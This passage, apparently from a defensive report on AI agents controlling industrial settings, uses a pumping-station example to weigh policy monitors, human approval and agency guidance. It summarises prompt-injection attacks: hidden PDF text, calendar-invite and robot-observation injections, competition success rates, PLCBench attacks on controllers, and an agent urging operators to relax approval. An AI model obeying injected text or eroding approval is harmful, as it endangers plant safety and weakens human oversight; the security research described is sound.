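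For the settings under the rule, the company loses much of the benefit it wanted from the agent. It can reduce the loss by keeping the list of protected settings short. Girrens and Wang suggest separate trust requirements for individual values, and explicit checks that can raise a value's trust. A simple version for the station would let outside text lengthen the closing time but never shorten it. This would accept the genuine bulletin and reject the altered one. An engineer would first have to confirm that slower closing is always safer on this pipe, because it might not be during a burst.

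The monitor could also pass refused changes to a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes this approach and adds a planner that looks for ways to finish a task without breaking a rule, so fewer requests need approval. No attacks succeeded in its tests, but the researchers assumed the person would stop every harmful request.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Critics object that a monitor enforces only what its policy states. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if its rules do. The safety layer in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* limits the machine but contains no model of the coating process, so its developers judge the finished coating separately. Malik and colleagues note that their rules for permitted values work by matching text patterns, which cannot express every constraint that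 matters. A water company, for example, would have trouble writing "not while the flow is high" as a pattern.

A language model can also introduce errors into the policy itself. FORGE offers the option of using a language model to translate a plain-language policy into Datalog, and the translation may omit a condition or invent one. People then have to check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. If a company skips this check, the part of the system it decided to trust depends on a language model's unchecked translation.

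Another objection is that attackers can target the policy and the monitor instead. If somebody changes the minimum closing time in the policy from 5 seconds to 1, the monitor will allow the agent to set a time that is too short. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the monitor and its records are intact, and Jamshidi and colleagues exclude attacks on their catalogue and checking program. At Microsoft, the teams that own each tool keep its policy in a shared repository, where a reviewer has to approve every change. An approved change takes effect within 30 seconds, even if it is malicious and the reviewer missed it. Some of the agents can also write to corporate and development services, so a company that copies the design has to make sure that its agents cannot write to the policy repository.

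Poor separation makes the monitor easier to attack. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents and found that all four enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over that code may also be able to switch off the permission check. Operating systems have long avoided this problem by running the check and the code with different privileges. The water company can separate them too, by using a separate account or a separate computer.

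A monitor on the agent's path to the PLC doesn't cover every other path. Operators at Joo and Kim's plant can change setpoints through the supervisory control software, and the plant's records include a series of setpoint changes that came from outside the agent's server. The agent's safety layer would not have checked those changes.

Supporters can answer that these are familiar problems. A small program with fixed rules is much easier to protect than a language model, and drawing boundaries and listing threats works well for it. The attacker in the worked example can alter one bulletin and can reach the policy only if the agent can. The reply is convincing for that attacker, but less so for an intruder inside the company's network, who may find it easier to change one policy file than a dozen controllers.

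A monitor also can't make a compromised model do something useful. The attacker's bulletin might persuade the agent to ignore falling pressure or leave a worn valve out of its report, and a rule about writes can't prevent either omission because the agent hasn't attempted a write. The company therefore needs alarms and routine inspections that don't depend on the agent.

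## The view that people should decide and language models should advise

On this view, the engineer who reads a supplier's bulletin should also decide whether to change the valve. A language model may summarise the bulletin, compare it with the sensor logs and suggest a closing time, but nothing happens until a person acts on the suggestion. The guarded path refused both the genuine bulletin and the altered one, whereas an engineer can phone the supplier to ask which is real.

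The main official statement of this position is the joint guidance of December 2025 by CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). By safety they mean physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a chemical process from hurting people. They argue that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone, and that models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. Neither reason involves an attacker, so the advice would still apply if somebody solved prompt injection. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies give reasons for it but no test results.

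### What the December guidance rules out and what it allows

That one sentence is stricter than most of the document.

| Use of AI | The agencies' position |
|---|---|
| A language model makes a safety decision | Almost certainly should not happen |
| An AI system has standing access into the control network | Prefer designs that avoid it |
| AI controls equipment with no person in the loop | Limit it |
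| AI updates control logic while the plant runs | Use caution, and add safety thresholds, separate sensors or points where a person can step in |
| AI recommends a change to operators | Acceptable, through the site's normal process for approving changes |
| Small predictive models run on PLCs | Listed as an existing use |

The agencies use the word "limit", which is weaker than "forbid". When they place language models in the business networks, they are also describing current practice more than setting a rule. A water company could therefore let an agent write some setpoints under supervision and still claim to follow the guidance.

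The company would have to work out which settings involve a safety decision. The valve's closing time and the alarm threshold clearly do. The pressure setpoint is harder to classify because the size of the change also matters. In a pipe rated for 16 bar, raising the setpoint from 5 bar to 6 is routine, but raising it to 15 is not.

The agencies also want companies to ask whether an established technology would do the job before considering AI. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, meant to cut downtime by 25%. The risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early, which would waste money but injure nobody.

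A company may not be entirely free to keep models away from its controls, because suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection for the AI to work. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of the AI in the contract, along with control over when AI features are switched on.

### Pushing data out of the control network

An agent that advises still needs sensor readings. If it fetches them from inside the control network, it needs a connection and an account there, and an intruder who takes over the agent can use both. The agencies prefer push-based export, in which a program inside the control network sends selected data out and nothing outside can open a connection back in. They recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that keeps records of what passes. At the pumping station, it could look like this:

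```
OFFICE NETWORK     agent --> recommendation --> engineer
                     ^                             |
STAGING AREA       copy of logs                    |  (own login)
                     ^                             v
CONTROL NETWORK    exporter <-- PLC <------ operator screen
```

The agent no longer writes the configuration file, and no program sends its output to the PLC. An intruder who controls the agent can still read the logs and try to mislead the engineer.

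Exported data can help an attacker. The agencies single out network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents, which stay useful for years. They also warn that ordinary readings may be kept longer than intended if someone trains a model on them. The exporter should send pressures and flows but not the diagrams.

The design also does not protect against a false figure that the engineer believes. Push-based export removes the automatic route into the control network, but if the altered bulletin recommends 5 seconds and the agent repeats it, the engineer can still type that number in.

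### Falling back to ordinary control

The agencies say that any process using AI needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set performance thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI system, and their emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace it.

This is fairly easy at the pumping station, because the PLC controls the pumps and the agent only proposes settings. If the agent becomes unavailable, the pumps keep running on the last values they received. Those values may be the problem, though, so the company also needs an engineer-approved baseline configuration that the agent cannot overwrite.

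Fully manual operation is a less reliable fallback than it sounds. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. An industry coalition that wants more spending on OT security publicised the figure, which covers manual operation in general rather than at plants with agents. Still, the figure suggests that most companies should plan to fall back on conventional automation and treat manual control as a stopgap.

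### What official guidance added in 2026

The December document covers AI of every kind. In spring 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers agents in office and business computing and refers readers to the December principles for governance in OT.

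Its main change is to sort uses by the risk of the task. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and should never give them broad access to critical systems. The agencies also add rules about authority:

- System designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and the agent does not.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges.
- An agent that is uncertain stops and passes the matter to a person.
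- Organisations regularly test whether an agent can get around its human reviewers.

The document recommends using agents only for low-risk work, yet it gives detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, probably because the agencies expect companies to go further than this. They also advise increasing an agent's autonomy in stages, and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Under this advice, the water company would find it hard to justify an agent that writes closing times, but one that drafts maintenance summaries would be an obvious place to start.

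Besides human judgement, the agencies recommend existing security frameworks, catalogues such as ATLAS, and hard constraints that an agent cannot override. Their advice therefore overlaps with the other approaches to threat modelling.

Two Australian notices later in 2026 took the same position. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact actions. In August, after an incident in which an agent behaved in unintended ways, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review and approve what their agents do.

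In October, US agencies turned to incidents that agents cause by themselves. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. The term "super intelligence" follows an executive order of 29 September which, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, told US agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

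The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this includes moving physical actuators without authorisation but excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed those. If the agent changed the valve unprompted, the company would be dealing with a control incident, but if it followed an order injected into a bulletin, this would be an ordinary cyber attack. The pipe would burst in both cases, so the company needs one emergency procedure that works before anybody knows the cause.

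### Osprey and approval before writing

Osprey, the framework behind the assistant at the Advanced Light Source, lets the model prepare changes and carry them out once a person approves. The accelerator's operators have good reason to be careful about the changes an agent makes. It supplies X-ray and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations, and each interruption to the beam loses them at least half an hour and sometimes several hours.

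The ordinary agent loop chooses one action at a time. Osprey is plan-first, which means that the model writes out the whole job before any tool runs. Hellert and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. A model turns the conversation into a short task description, and may add material from documents, databases and notes stored about the user.
2. It judges each available tool separately as relevant or irrelevant, and only the relevant ones go forward.
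3. It writes a complete plan that shows which earlier result each step depends on.
4. If plan review is on, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
5. Osprey runs the plan and pauses before actions that need approval. It saves its state, so the work can resume after a long wait.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, Osprey's may already have received untrusted text from stored notes and documents before it writes a plan. A malicious sentence in that text could influence the plan, and the operator would have to spot the problem. Osprey can also replan after an error. A company that copies the design should require approval for any revised plan, because approval of the original does not cover the changes.

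Osprey separates analysis from action with two modes. Read-only scripts can retrieve and plot data but cannot change the machine. Write-enabled scripts can send values to the control system, and by default an operator must approve them before they run. The Advanced Light Source requires approval for all writes. As safeguards in addition to approval, Osprey can enforce limits on individual channels, which are the named values in the control system, and can hold lists of channels that scripts may or may not change.

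### The accelerator experiment

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes a measurement that the assistant prepared and ran from a single request. The measurement involved insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that affects both the electron beam and the light it produces. The user wanted to know if the beam's vertical size depended on whether a gap was opening or closing, an effect called hysteresis.

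The assistant had to find the largest and smallest gaps each device had used in the previous three days. It then had to move each device from the largest gap to the smallest and back, sampling 30 points across the range. At each point, it waited five seconds for the magnet to settle and measured the beam size five times in about a second. Finally, it plotted beam size against gap.

The assistant first identified which of roughly 10,000 key channels the request referred to and retrieved their history. It then generated three Python scripts, one to calculate the range, one to move the magnets and take measurements, and one to draw the plots. Only the second script had to write to the machine. For each script, the model wrote a plan, then a format for the results, and finally the code. The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected.

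Preparation fell from several hours of an expert's time to a few minutes, which Hellert and colleagues describe as a hundredfold improvement. The measurement still took about an hour. If preparation used to take four hours and now takes three minutes, the whole job drops from five hours to slightly more than one. That is about a fivefold gain, which is still large for a machine that 40 groups are waiting to use.

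The assistant saved time even with human approval switched on. An expert spends far longer writing a script than reading one, so the assistant can do most of the work while a person still decides whether to run the script. One successful task doesn't show how often the assistant writes bad scripts or how often operators reject them, and nobody attacked the assistant during the task.

If the experiment's script samples 30 points in each direction, it sends about 60 setpoints to every device, one roughly every six seconds. The operator can't sensibly approve each setpoint, so they approve the program that will generate them and have to work out from the code what it will do.

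### Approval settings as an asset

Osprey's operators can change the level of oversight during a session. Typing `/planning:on` turns on plan review, and `/approval:selective` changes which actions need approval. Neither command changes the deployment's own settings. Hellert and colleagues say the framework also allows fully automated execution when oversight isn't required.

Being able to switch approval on or off is convenient for a facility that alternates between routine plots and delicate experiments. It also makes the approval setting something to protect, like a password or a pressure limit, because an attacker who can switch approval off no longer has to fool the person who gives it. The control-room assistant is also available remotely, so someone who steals an operator's session might be able to try switching approval off.

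The attacker who can alter only one bulletin cannot type a command at the water company, but they might still reach the approval setting if an employee pastes the bulletin into the chat and the software treats a line of it as a command, or if the agent has a tool that can send messages through the same channel. They could also have the agent suggest to the operator that approval is causing delays and should be relaxed. The National Law Review reports that NIST, NSA and CISA, in their October practices, tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often, and an approval switch within the agent's reach would be a misconfiguration.

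The water company could let operators tighten approval requirements at any time but require a second person, using a separate system, to loosen them. Changes to these requirements should go into a log that the agent cannot edit, and any loosening should expire at the end of the shift. Changes to the closing time and the alarm threshold should always require approval.

Approval also has to apply to exactly what runs. If the agent can edit a file after the engineer has approved it, or write the summary that the engineer reads instead of the file, approval means very little. A sound procedure for the station would go like this:

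1. The agent submits a proposed file to a separate approval program and cannot change it afterwards.
2. The program compares the file with the current one and displays each old and new value, the permitted range and the sources the agent had read. The agent's explanation appears separately, marked as its own claim.
3. The engineer approves, edits or rejects the change under a personal login.
4. The program signs the approved file and gives the approval an expiry time.
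5. The loader accepts only a signed file that has not expired, and checks that the plant is still in the state the engineer saw.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend similar measures for agents in general, including signed commands and credentials issued only when a privileged action needs them. The procedure ensures that a person made the decision, but not that the person would notice a bad value.

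### Where the agencies and Osprey differ

| Question | December guidance | Osprey at the Advanced Light Source |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the model run? | Typically in the business networks | On a computer in the control-room network, or with a cloud provider through the laboratory's gateway |
| How does it get plant data? | From data pushed out of the control network | By querying the archive and the control system |
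| Can its output reach equipment? | Limited unless a person is in the loop | Yes, after an operator approves |
| What does the person do? | Considers a recommendation through the usual change process | Approves, edits or rejects a plan or script |

The agencies' guidance and Osprey both keep a person in the decision, so they agree more than the table suggests. They disagree about standing access. The agencies want a compromised AI system to have no path into the plant, whereas Osprey has such a path and relies on approval, modes and channel limits to control it. If those controls fail at the Advanced Light Source, the most likely result is lost beam time or damaged hardware, and there are specialists around the machine. A water company's customers have not agreed to be part of an experiment, and many pumping stations have nobody on site. These are good reasons for the company to start with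 the agencies' arrangement, even if Osprey's works well at the Advanced Light Source.

### Delay, lost benefit and lost skill

Human approval can come too late. A pressure surge lasts seconds, and even a slow leak can get much worse while an engineer drives to the station. Defenders of human approval reply that a language model shouldn't handle a surge either. The agencies themselves warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing that some control systems need, while relief valves and fixed control logic can act at once. The reply fails for problems that are too fast for a person and too unusual for a fixed rule. RisConFix repaired drones in mid-air, where waiting for approval could have meant a crash. A person could approve a fallback in advance, such as landing at the nearest safe place, but this would give up the repairs that let most missions continue.

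Approval also takes up some of the labour the agent was meant to save. This matters little when one decision covers hours of preparation, as it did at the accelerator, but more at a plant like Joo and Kim's, where someone would have to be available several times per run to approve small adjustments. The agencies' question about established technology is useful in such cases, because an ordinary controller can make frequent small corrections without a language model. The model can then advise on the controller's targets, which are set less often.

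The loss of manual skill is the hardest objection to answer, because people need that skill to make decisions and relying on the model may weaken it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment without it and may miss a danger that the model also missed. They see human involvement as part of the solution, since it keeps people in practice. But an engineer who approves ten well-written proposals a week gets practice only in approving them, and may not have calculated a safe closing time for years.

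The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration and temperature readings and their own senses. The water company could go further and have engineers work out some settings before they see the agent's suggestion, and run the station without the agent for a few days each year. Both would take up some of the time the agent saves, but the company would learn whether its fallback works before needing it.

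## Whether injected text can reach the equipment

Much of the disagreement between the four views is about how much weight to give prompt injection. People who would extend the existing methods treat it as one row in the threat table. People who treat the model as compromised assume that injection always works, so they don't need to measure how often it does. A water company that wants to leave its agent some freedom needs that measurement to decide whether the freedom is worth the risk.

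Three things have to happen before the altered bulletin can burst the pipe, so the chance of damage is a product:

```
chance of damage = chance that the agent follows the text
                 x chance that the control system accepts the write, if the agent follows the text
                 x chance of lasting harm, if the control system accepts the write
```

There is evidence on each factor, but it comes from different systems, and none of the studies below measured all three together.

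### Demonstrations on pumps and household devices

Early tests on physical machines used direct requests instead of hidden text. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) presented RoboPAIR, a program in which one language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model that controls a robot agrees to it. The program separately checks whether the robot could execute the resulting commands. The researchers tried RoboPAIR on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, often with a success rate of 100%. Unlike the attacker at the pumping station, the attacker in these tests could talk to the robot.

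In July 2025, text hidden in a PDF led a language model to switch on a simulated pump. The security blogger veganmosfet, in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of Siemens WinCC, a program that operators use to supervise industrial plants. An open-source connector from GitHub let the model read and write the plant's values. The blogger then asked the model to summarise a PDF attached to an e-mail. The PDF looked like an ordinary request for a pay review, but it also contained white text on a white background. The model wrote the summary and also switched on the pump, which the user had not asked for.

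One person built the mock-up and ran the test, and the post gives no success rate. The test involved no real pump, and the damaged machines in the post are part of a fictional story about a factory. The connector was a community project, so the result is weak evidence about Siemens's own products. The user had also already clicked "always accept" for writes, which removed the confirmation step. That setting is the most realistic part of the scenario, since people who see the same confirmation box all day tend to look for a way to get rid of it.

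*Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, a follow-up veganmosfet published that November, tested text hidden in a web page on six models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-5. All six switched on a simulated pump. The same text worked on the four openly available models, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed its own version, and GPT-5 took the most effort. The write tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment, but this did not stop any of the models. The agent had no permission checks, and the blogger tuned the attacks by hand. The experiment therefore shows that a working text exists for each model, but not how long an outsider would need to find one.

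Better evidence comes from a commercial product connected to real devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations whose titles contained instructions for Google's Gemini assistant, which read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user thanked it, Gemini switched on a boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights in an apartment. The attacker needed only the victim's e-mail address and a calendar that would accept the invitation.

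As a safeguard, Google's design let only the assistant's central planner start other agents, so the calendar agent could not directly start the one that controls the home. But the calendar agent returned its output, including the injected text, to the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness in their three-agent system.

Nassi and his co-authors attacked only their own accounts. They report what they could make the assistant do but not how often the attacks succeeded. They informed Google in February 2025, and Google later added confirmations for sensitive actions and software to detect injected text. The published attacks may no longer work, but they show that the problem affected a deployed product as well as home-made mock-ups.

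### Success rates in a simulated kitchen

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded by repeating them under fixed conditions, with 252 runs in a household simulator. One to three robots had an ordinary job, such as putting food in a fridge, while GPT-4o-mini planned the work and chose their actions. The study tests much the same route as the ground-robot threat model, which Nagaraja and Bahsi also worked on and in which a sign in front of a camera could change the robot's plan.

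The attacker's text entered either through the task instruction or through the robots' observations, as though a camera had read it from a notice. In the main test, the attacker wanted a robot to break a mug and an egg. The researchers tried five approaches on one robot, with ten runs each. Without an attack, the robot finished its job in seven of ten runs.

| Approach | Harmful actions completed | Runs in which the robot finished its job |
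|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 35% | 7 of 10 |
| Claim to be a system override | 50% | 0 of 10 |
| False safety notice | 65% | 2 of 10 |
| False report of a broken appliance | 10% | 0 of 10 |
| Command in a format that robots use | 65% | 3 of 10 |

Almost every harmful action the model attempted went ahead. The simulator rejected an attempt in only one run, because the robot did not meet a physical precondition. The researchers assumed a system without filters or output checks, so the finding does not measure how well a check like the one at Joo and Kim's air-handling plant would work.

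The false report of a broken appliance caused few harmful actions, but it stopped the robot from finishing its job in all ten runs. An attacker can evidently halt useful work without causing a harmful write. In ten of the 80 single-robot runs on this job, the robot carried out the attacker's goal and also finished its own work, so a supervisor who checked only that the job was done would have missed the attack.

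Longer attacks were harder to complete. When the goal was a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in a microwave, the average share of harmful actions completed through the observation route fell from 63% to 15%. That difficulty offers little protection to the pumping station, where changing the valve's closing time takes a single write.

In the two-robot setup, a single call to the model chose both robots' actions. Injected text in the first robot's observations led the second to perform a harmful action in all five runs. When the researchers repeated this condition, it happened in three of five runs, so a rate based on five runs is only a rough estimate. Injected text in the second robot's observations never affected the first, which came earlier in the shared prompt. If the water company used one call to the model to manage several stations, a bulletin about one station could change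 the settings at another.

The researchers then gave each robot a separate call, which stopped the attack from spreading, and tried to adapt the attack to this defence. Eleven new versions failed to make the other robot act. The twelfth, which travelled through the robots' shared memory, presented the harmful action as a way to protect the food the other robot was moving. In one of five runs, that robot finished its job and then broke the egg.

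The percentages are a poor guide to a current system because GPT-4o-mini is an old, inexpensive model, and Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly instead of making software read it from an image. The simulator also doesn't model fires or injuries, so the study measures only what the robots did, not the harm their actions could cause.

### How often stronger models follow injected text

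The largest of these measurements comes from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered areas such as shopping, health care, programming and home automation. The attacker in each scenario controlled part of a single outside source, such as an e-mail or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent performed a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it.

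The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate the risk to the pumping station, because the valve's closing time changes whether or not the agent mentions it. If the harmful action alone counts, the rate is about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 1% and 3% for the more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main rounds. For every model, successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The attackers were still finding weaknesses at the end, so a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

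Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. That is a fair point about the attackers' knowledge, but it doesn't account for their skill. The rates average over everyone who entered, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert who concentrated on one water company might do better than the average entrant, even with less information.

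Software can also adapt an attack to a particular model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, had one language model write injections and another score the target's response. Their program kept the most promising versions, rewrote them and tried again. They tested it on 80 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal from the AgentDojo benchmark. Attacks that were not tailored to one task succeeded 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7% of the time against GPT-5.

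The general-purpose attacks succeeded against GPT-5 at least once within four separate attempts on 30% of the combinations, which is less reassuring than the success rate per attempt. The attacker's model mattered about as much as the target. When the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A published rate can therefore become too high as new models resist better, or too low as attackers get better tools.

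Attacks that work on one model can also work on others, though mostly when the first model is more robust. In the competition, the 44 stored attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Injections that Hofer and colleagues had optimised on the weaker Qwen3-4B, using a method that needs access to a model's internals, worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A water company therefore gains little by keeping its choice of model secret if the attacker can develop attacks on a more robust one.

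These rates mostly describe how well a model's own training resists attack. Separate defences should be tested in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The models in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. When the competition's organisers replayed their stored attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

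### From office tasks to control systems

Most of this evidence concerns e-mail, payments, bookings and code. It carries over to a plant in one important respect: an agent reads a supplier's bulletin the same way it reads any other document, and changes a setpoint through the same kind of tool call it uses to send a message. The tests on the simulated pump suggest that mentioning industrial equipment in a tool's description does not reliably make a model cautious.

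Attack success rates vary too much between office tasks to infer a rate for physical equipment such as a pumping station. Against Qwen3-4B, a bare, unoptimised instruction worked about 25% of the time in messaging and 20% in banking, but almost never in travel booking or in work with e-mail and files. Hofer and his co-authors also developed general-purpose attacks without using the travel tasks. On those tasks, the attacks never worked against GPT-5, although they still worked against Qwen3-4B.

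The rates may understate the danger there because the attack fits the agent's job so well. GPT-5 tended to ignore claims of special authority in injected text, and the attacks that succeeded built on the task the user had already set. The twelfth attack in the simulated kitchen worked similarly. A bulletin that recommends a new closing time fits the agent's job even better, since the company uses the agent to read bulletins and update settings.

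The harmful actions in the competition were related to the agent's task but always clearly against the user's wishes. The organisers left less obvious cases to later work. A closing time of 5 seconds is one such case, because an engineer might have good reasons to choose it. The bulletin's attacker could also use a false figure with no instruction attached. None of these tests examines this attack on its own, and a model that has learned to ignore suspicious commands may have no reason to doubt a number.

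Other differences make the attack harder at the station. An attacker writing the bulletin would have to guess what the agent is doing and which settings it can change, and would usually not find out why an attempt had failed. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, explains that an attack on a robot has to produce a valid command that the machine can execute, and that the same command can be safe in one place and disastrous in another. Timing matters similarly at the station, where a 5-second closure may do no harm at low flow. In an office benchmark, an e-mail to the wrong person counts as a success for the attacker no matter when the agent sends it.

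Office benchmarks are therefore good evidence that a company shouldn't rely on the model to refuse injected instructions, but the company can't use them to estimate the first factor in the chance of damage.

### From an accepted write to lasting harm

The injection studies examine only the agent's actions, while *PLCBench* also examines the effects on the process being controlled. It used four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers, each running four simulated processes that involved tanks and heating. Five models each made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240 attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 actions and one hour.

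The agents knew the PLC's network address, the process and the harmful condition they had to bring about. They had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its stored values mattered. An attempt counted as a success if the process stayed in the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The agent found the PLC's service | 191 |
| It obtained a valid reading | 142 |
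| The PLC accepted a write | 141 |
| A write changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| A warning condition lasted 5 seconds | 115 |
| The full harmful condition lasted 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other models managed between 5 and 15.

Of the 137 attempts that changed a relevant value, 75 had lasting impact and 62 did not, so an accepted write is a poor measure of harm. In a matched comparison on two of the PLCs, giving the attacking agents more detailed process readings raised the share of attempts that had lasting impact, among those that changed a relevant value, from 44% to 64%. The station's agent gets detailed sensor logs as part of its normal work.

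"Impact" here means something milder than damage. In one process, the agent had to keep a tank more than 85% full, while the protective logic activated only at 90%. The researchers didn't examine damage to equipment, and no operators were present to respond.

*PLCBench* gave its agents the harmful goal openly, so it did not test whether a bulletin could divert an agent from the job its owner gave it. The 31% figure therefore also shouldn't be read as the chance that a hijacked agent would cause harm.

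Once diverted, the station's agent would have an easier start than the agents in the experiment because it already has working access. The experimental agents failed to get a valid reading in 98 attempts, mostly because they could not work out how to communicate with two of the PLCs. However, the station's agent can change only three settings, and the attacker cannot steer it once the bulletin is out, whereas the experimental agents could write to any value they found, watch the result and adjust their approach for up to an hour.

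How much that protects the pipe depends on which setting is changed. The experimental agents often had to keep a process in a state that its control logic was acting to correct. But if the station were given a harmful pressure setpoint, the control logic itself would run the pumps until the pressure reached the new value. A harmful closing time also needs no continued intervention, because the surge comes the next time the valve shuts at high flow.

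### Demonstrations and confirmed incidents

All the attacks described so far were tests run on the researchers' own accounts and equipment or in simulations. None of these works documents a confirmed case of injected text causing physical damage outside a test. Because they report experiments rather than searches of incident records, the absence of one is only weak evidence that no such case exists.

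Attackers have disrupted physical operations through industrial controllers without using language models. *PLCBench* cites the malware Stuxnet and Triton as examples. Somebody who can already break into a plant's network may have little reason to hide instructions in a PDF, which the model might not follow. There may also be few targets so far, since even at the Advanced Photon Source the agents mostly read data.

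An attack could also go unrecognised. After a burst, an investigator would find a valid setting written by an authorised program, and on most sites the PLC would hold no record of why the program wrote it. The station's owner might blame an old pipe or a bad configuration.

Nassi and colleagues say the industry rates the danger as low partly because few attacks have happened outside the laboratory, and they think the industry is wrong. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. Their likelihood score depends on factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation time an attack needs, and nearly every attack scored "very likely" because it needs so little. The score is a reasonable measure of how easy an attack is, but it doesn't measure how often people attempt one.

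### A test of the whole chain

Researchers could measure all three factors together by combining the designs of these studies. They would give an agent an ordinary maintenance job and connect it to a real PLC and a simulated pipe through the write path that a real company uses. The attacker could alter only one supplier bulletin. In each run, the researchers would record whether the agent proposed a harmful value, whether the PLC accepted it, and whether the pressure in the simulated pipe exceeded its rating.

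The test would need four versions of the bulletin:

- a genuine one
- one with an injected instruction
- one with a false figure and no instruction
- one with both

The false figure on its own is the most informative version, because defences that look for commands may miss it. The genuine bulletin is necessary because, without it, an agent that ignored every bulletin would look perfectly secure despite being useless to the company. The attackers should also have a set number of tries to adapt their text to the defences, since the success rate of attacks that don't adapt is a poor guide to how often a determined opponent would succeed.

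Such a test would be practical. If the true rate of harm were about 5%, roughly 460 independent runs would estimate it to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The 240 attempts in *PLCBench* took 118 hours of PLC time, or about half an hour each. At that speed, one PLC could complete 460 runs in less than ten days, and four PLCs could test the four versions in parallel in the same time.

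A company could use the results to decide where to spend its money. If hardly any of the adapted bulletins led to a harmful proposal, the company could reasonably treat injection as one threat among many. If the agent often proposed harmful values but the PLC or the loader rejected them, the fixed limits would deserve most of the company's attention. If the values got through and the simulated pipe burst, the company would need to install a relief valve before getting a better model.

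Laboratory tests cannot measure how often someone would attempt such an injection against a real plant. To find out, companies that use agents would have to report unexplained setting changes, with a record of what the agent had read beforehand. Few could do so unless they already kept provenance records for their settings.

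## Whether checks and reviewers catch a harmful setting that looks valid

Both the guarded write path and human approval depend on recognising a bad change. A provenance rule can block a value because of where it came from, but once a company lets outside text influence a setting, a check or a reviewer has to judge the value itself.

Suppose the altered bulletin recommends a closing time of 1.5 seconds. The valve's controller would accept that value, but whether it is harmful depends on the pipe.

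### The surge from a fast closure

The pipe is 1,200 metres long. The water in it moves at 1.5 metres per second, and a pressure wave travels through the water at 1,200 metres per second. When the valve shuts, the water next to it stops first. The water behind runs into the stopped water and compresses, and the boundary between still and moving water travels back along the pipe as a pressure wave.

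In each second, the wave stops a column of water 1,200 metres long. The force on the valve equals the momentum that the column loses per second, and dividing the force by the area of the pipe gives the pressure. The area cancels out, which leaves the Joukowsky equation:

```
surge = density x wave speed x flow speed
      = 1,000 kg/m3 x 1,200 m/s x 1.5 m/s
      = 1,800,000 pascals, or 18 bar
```

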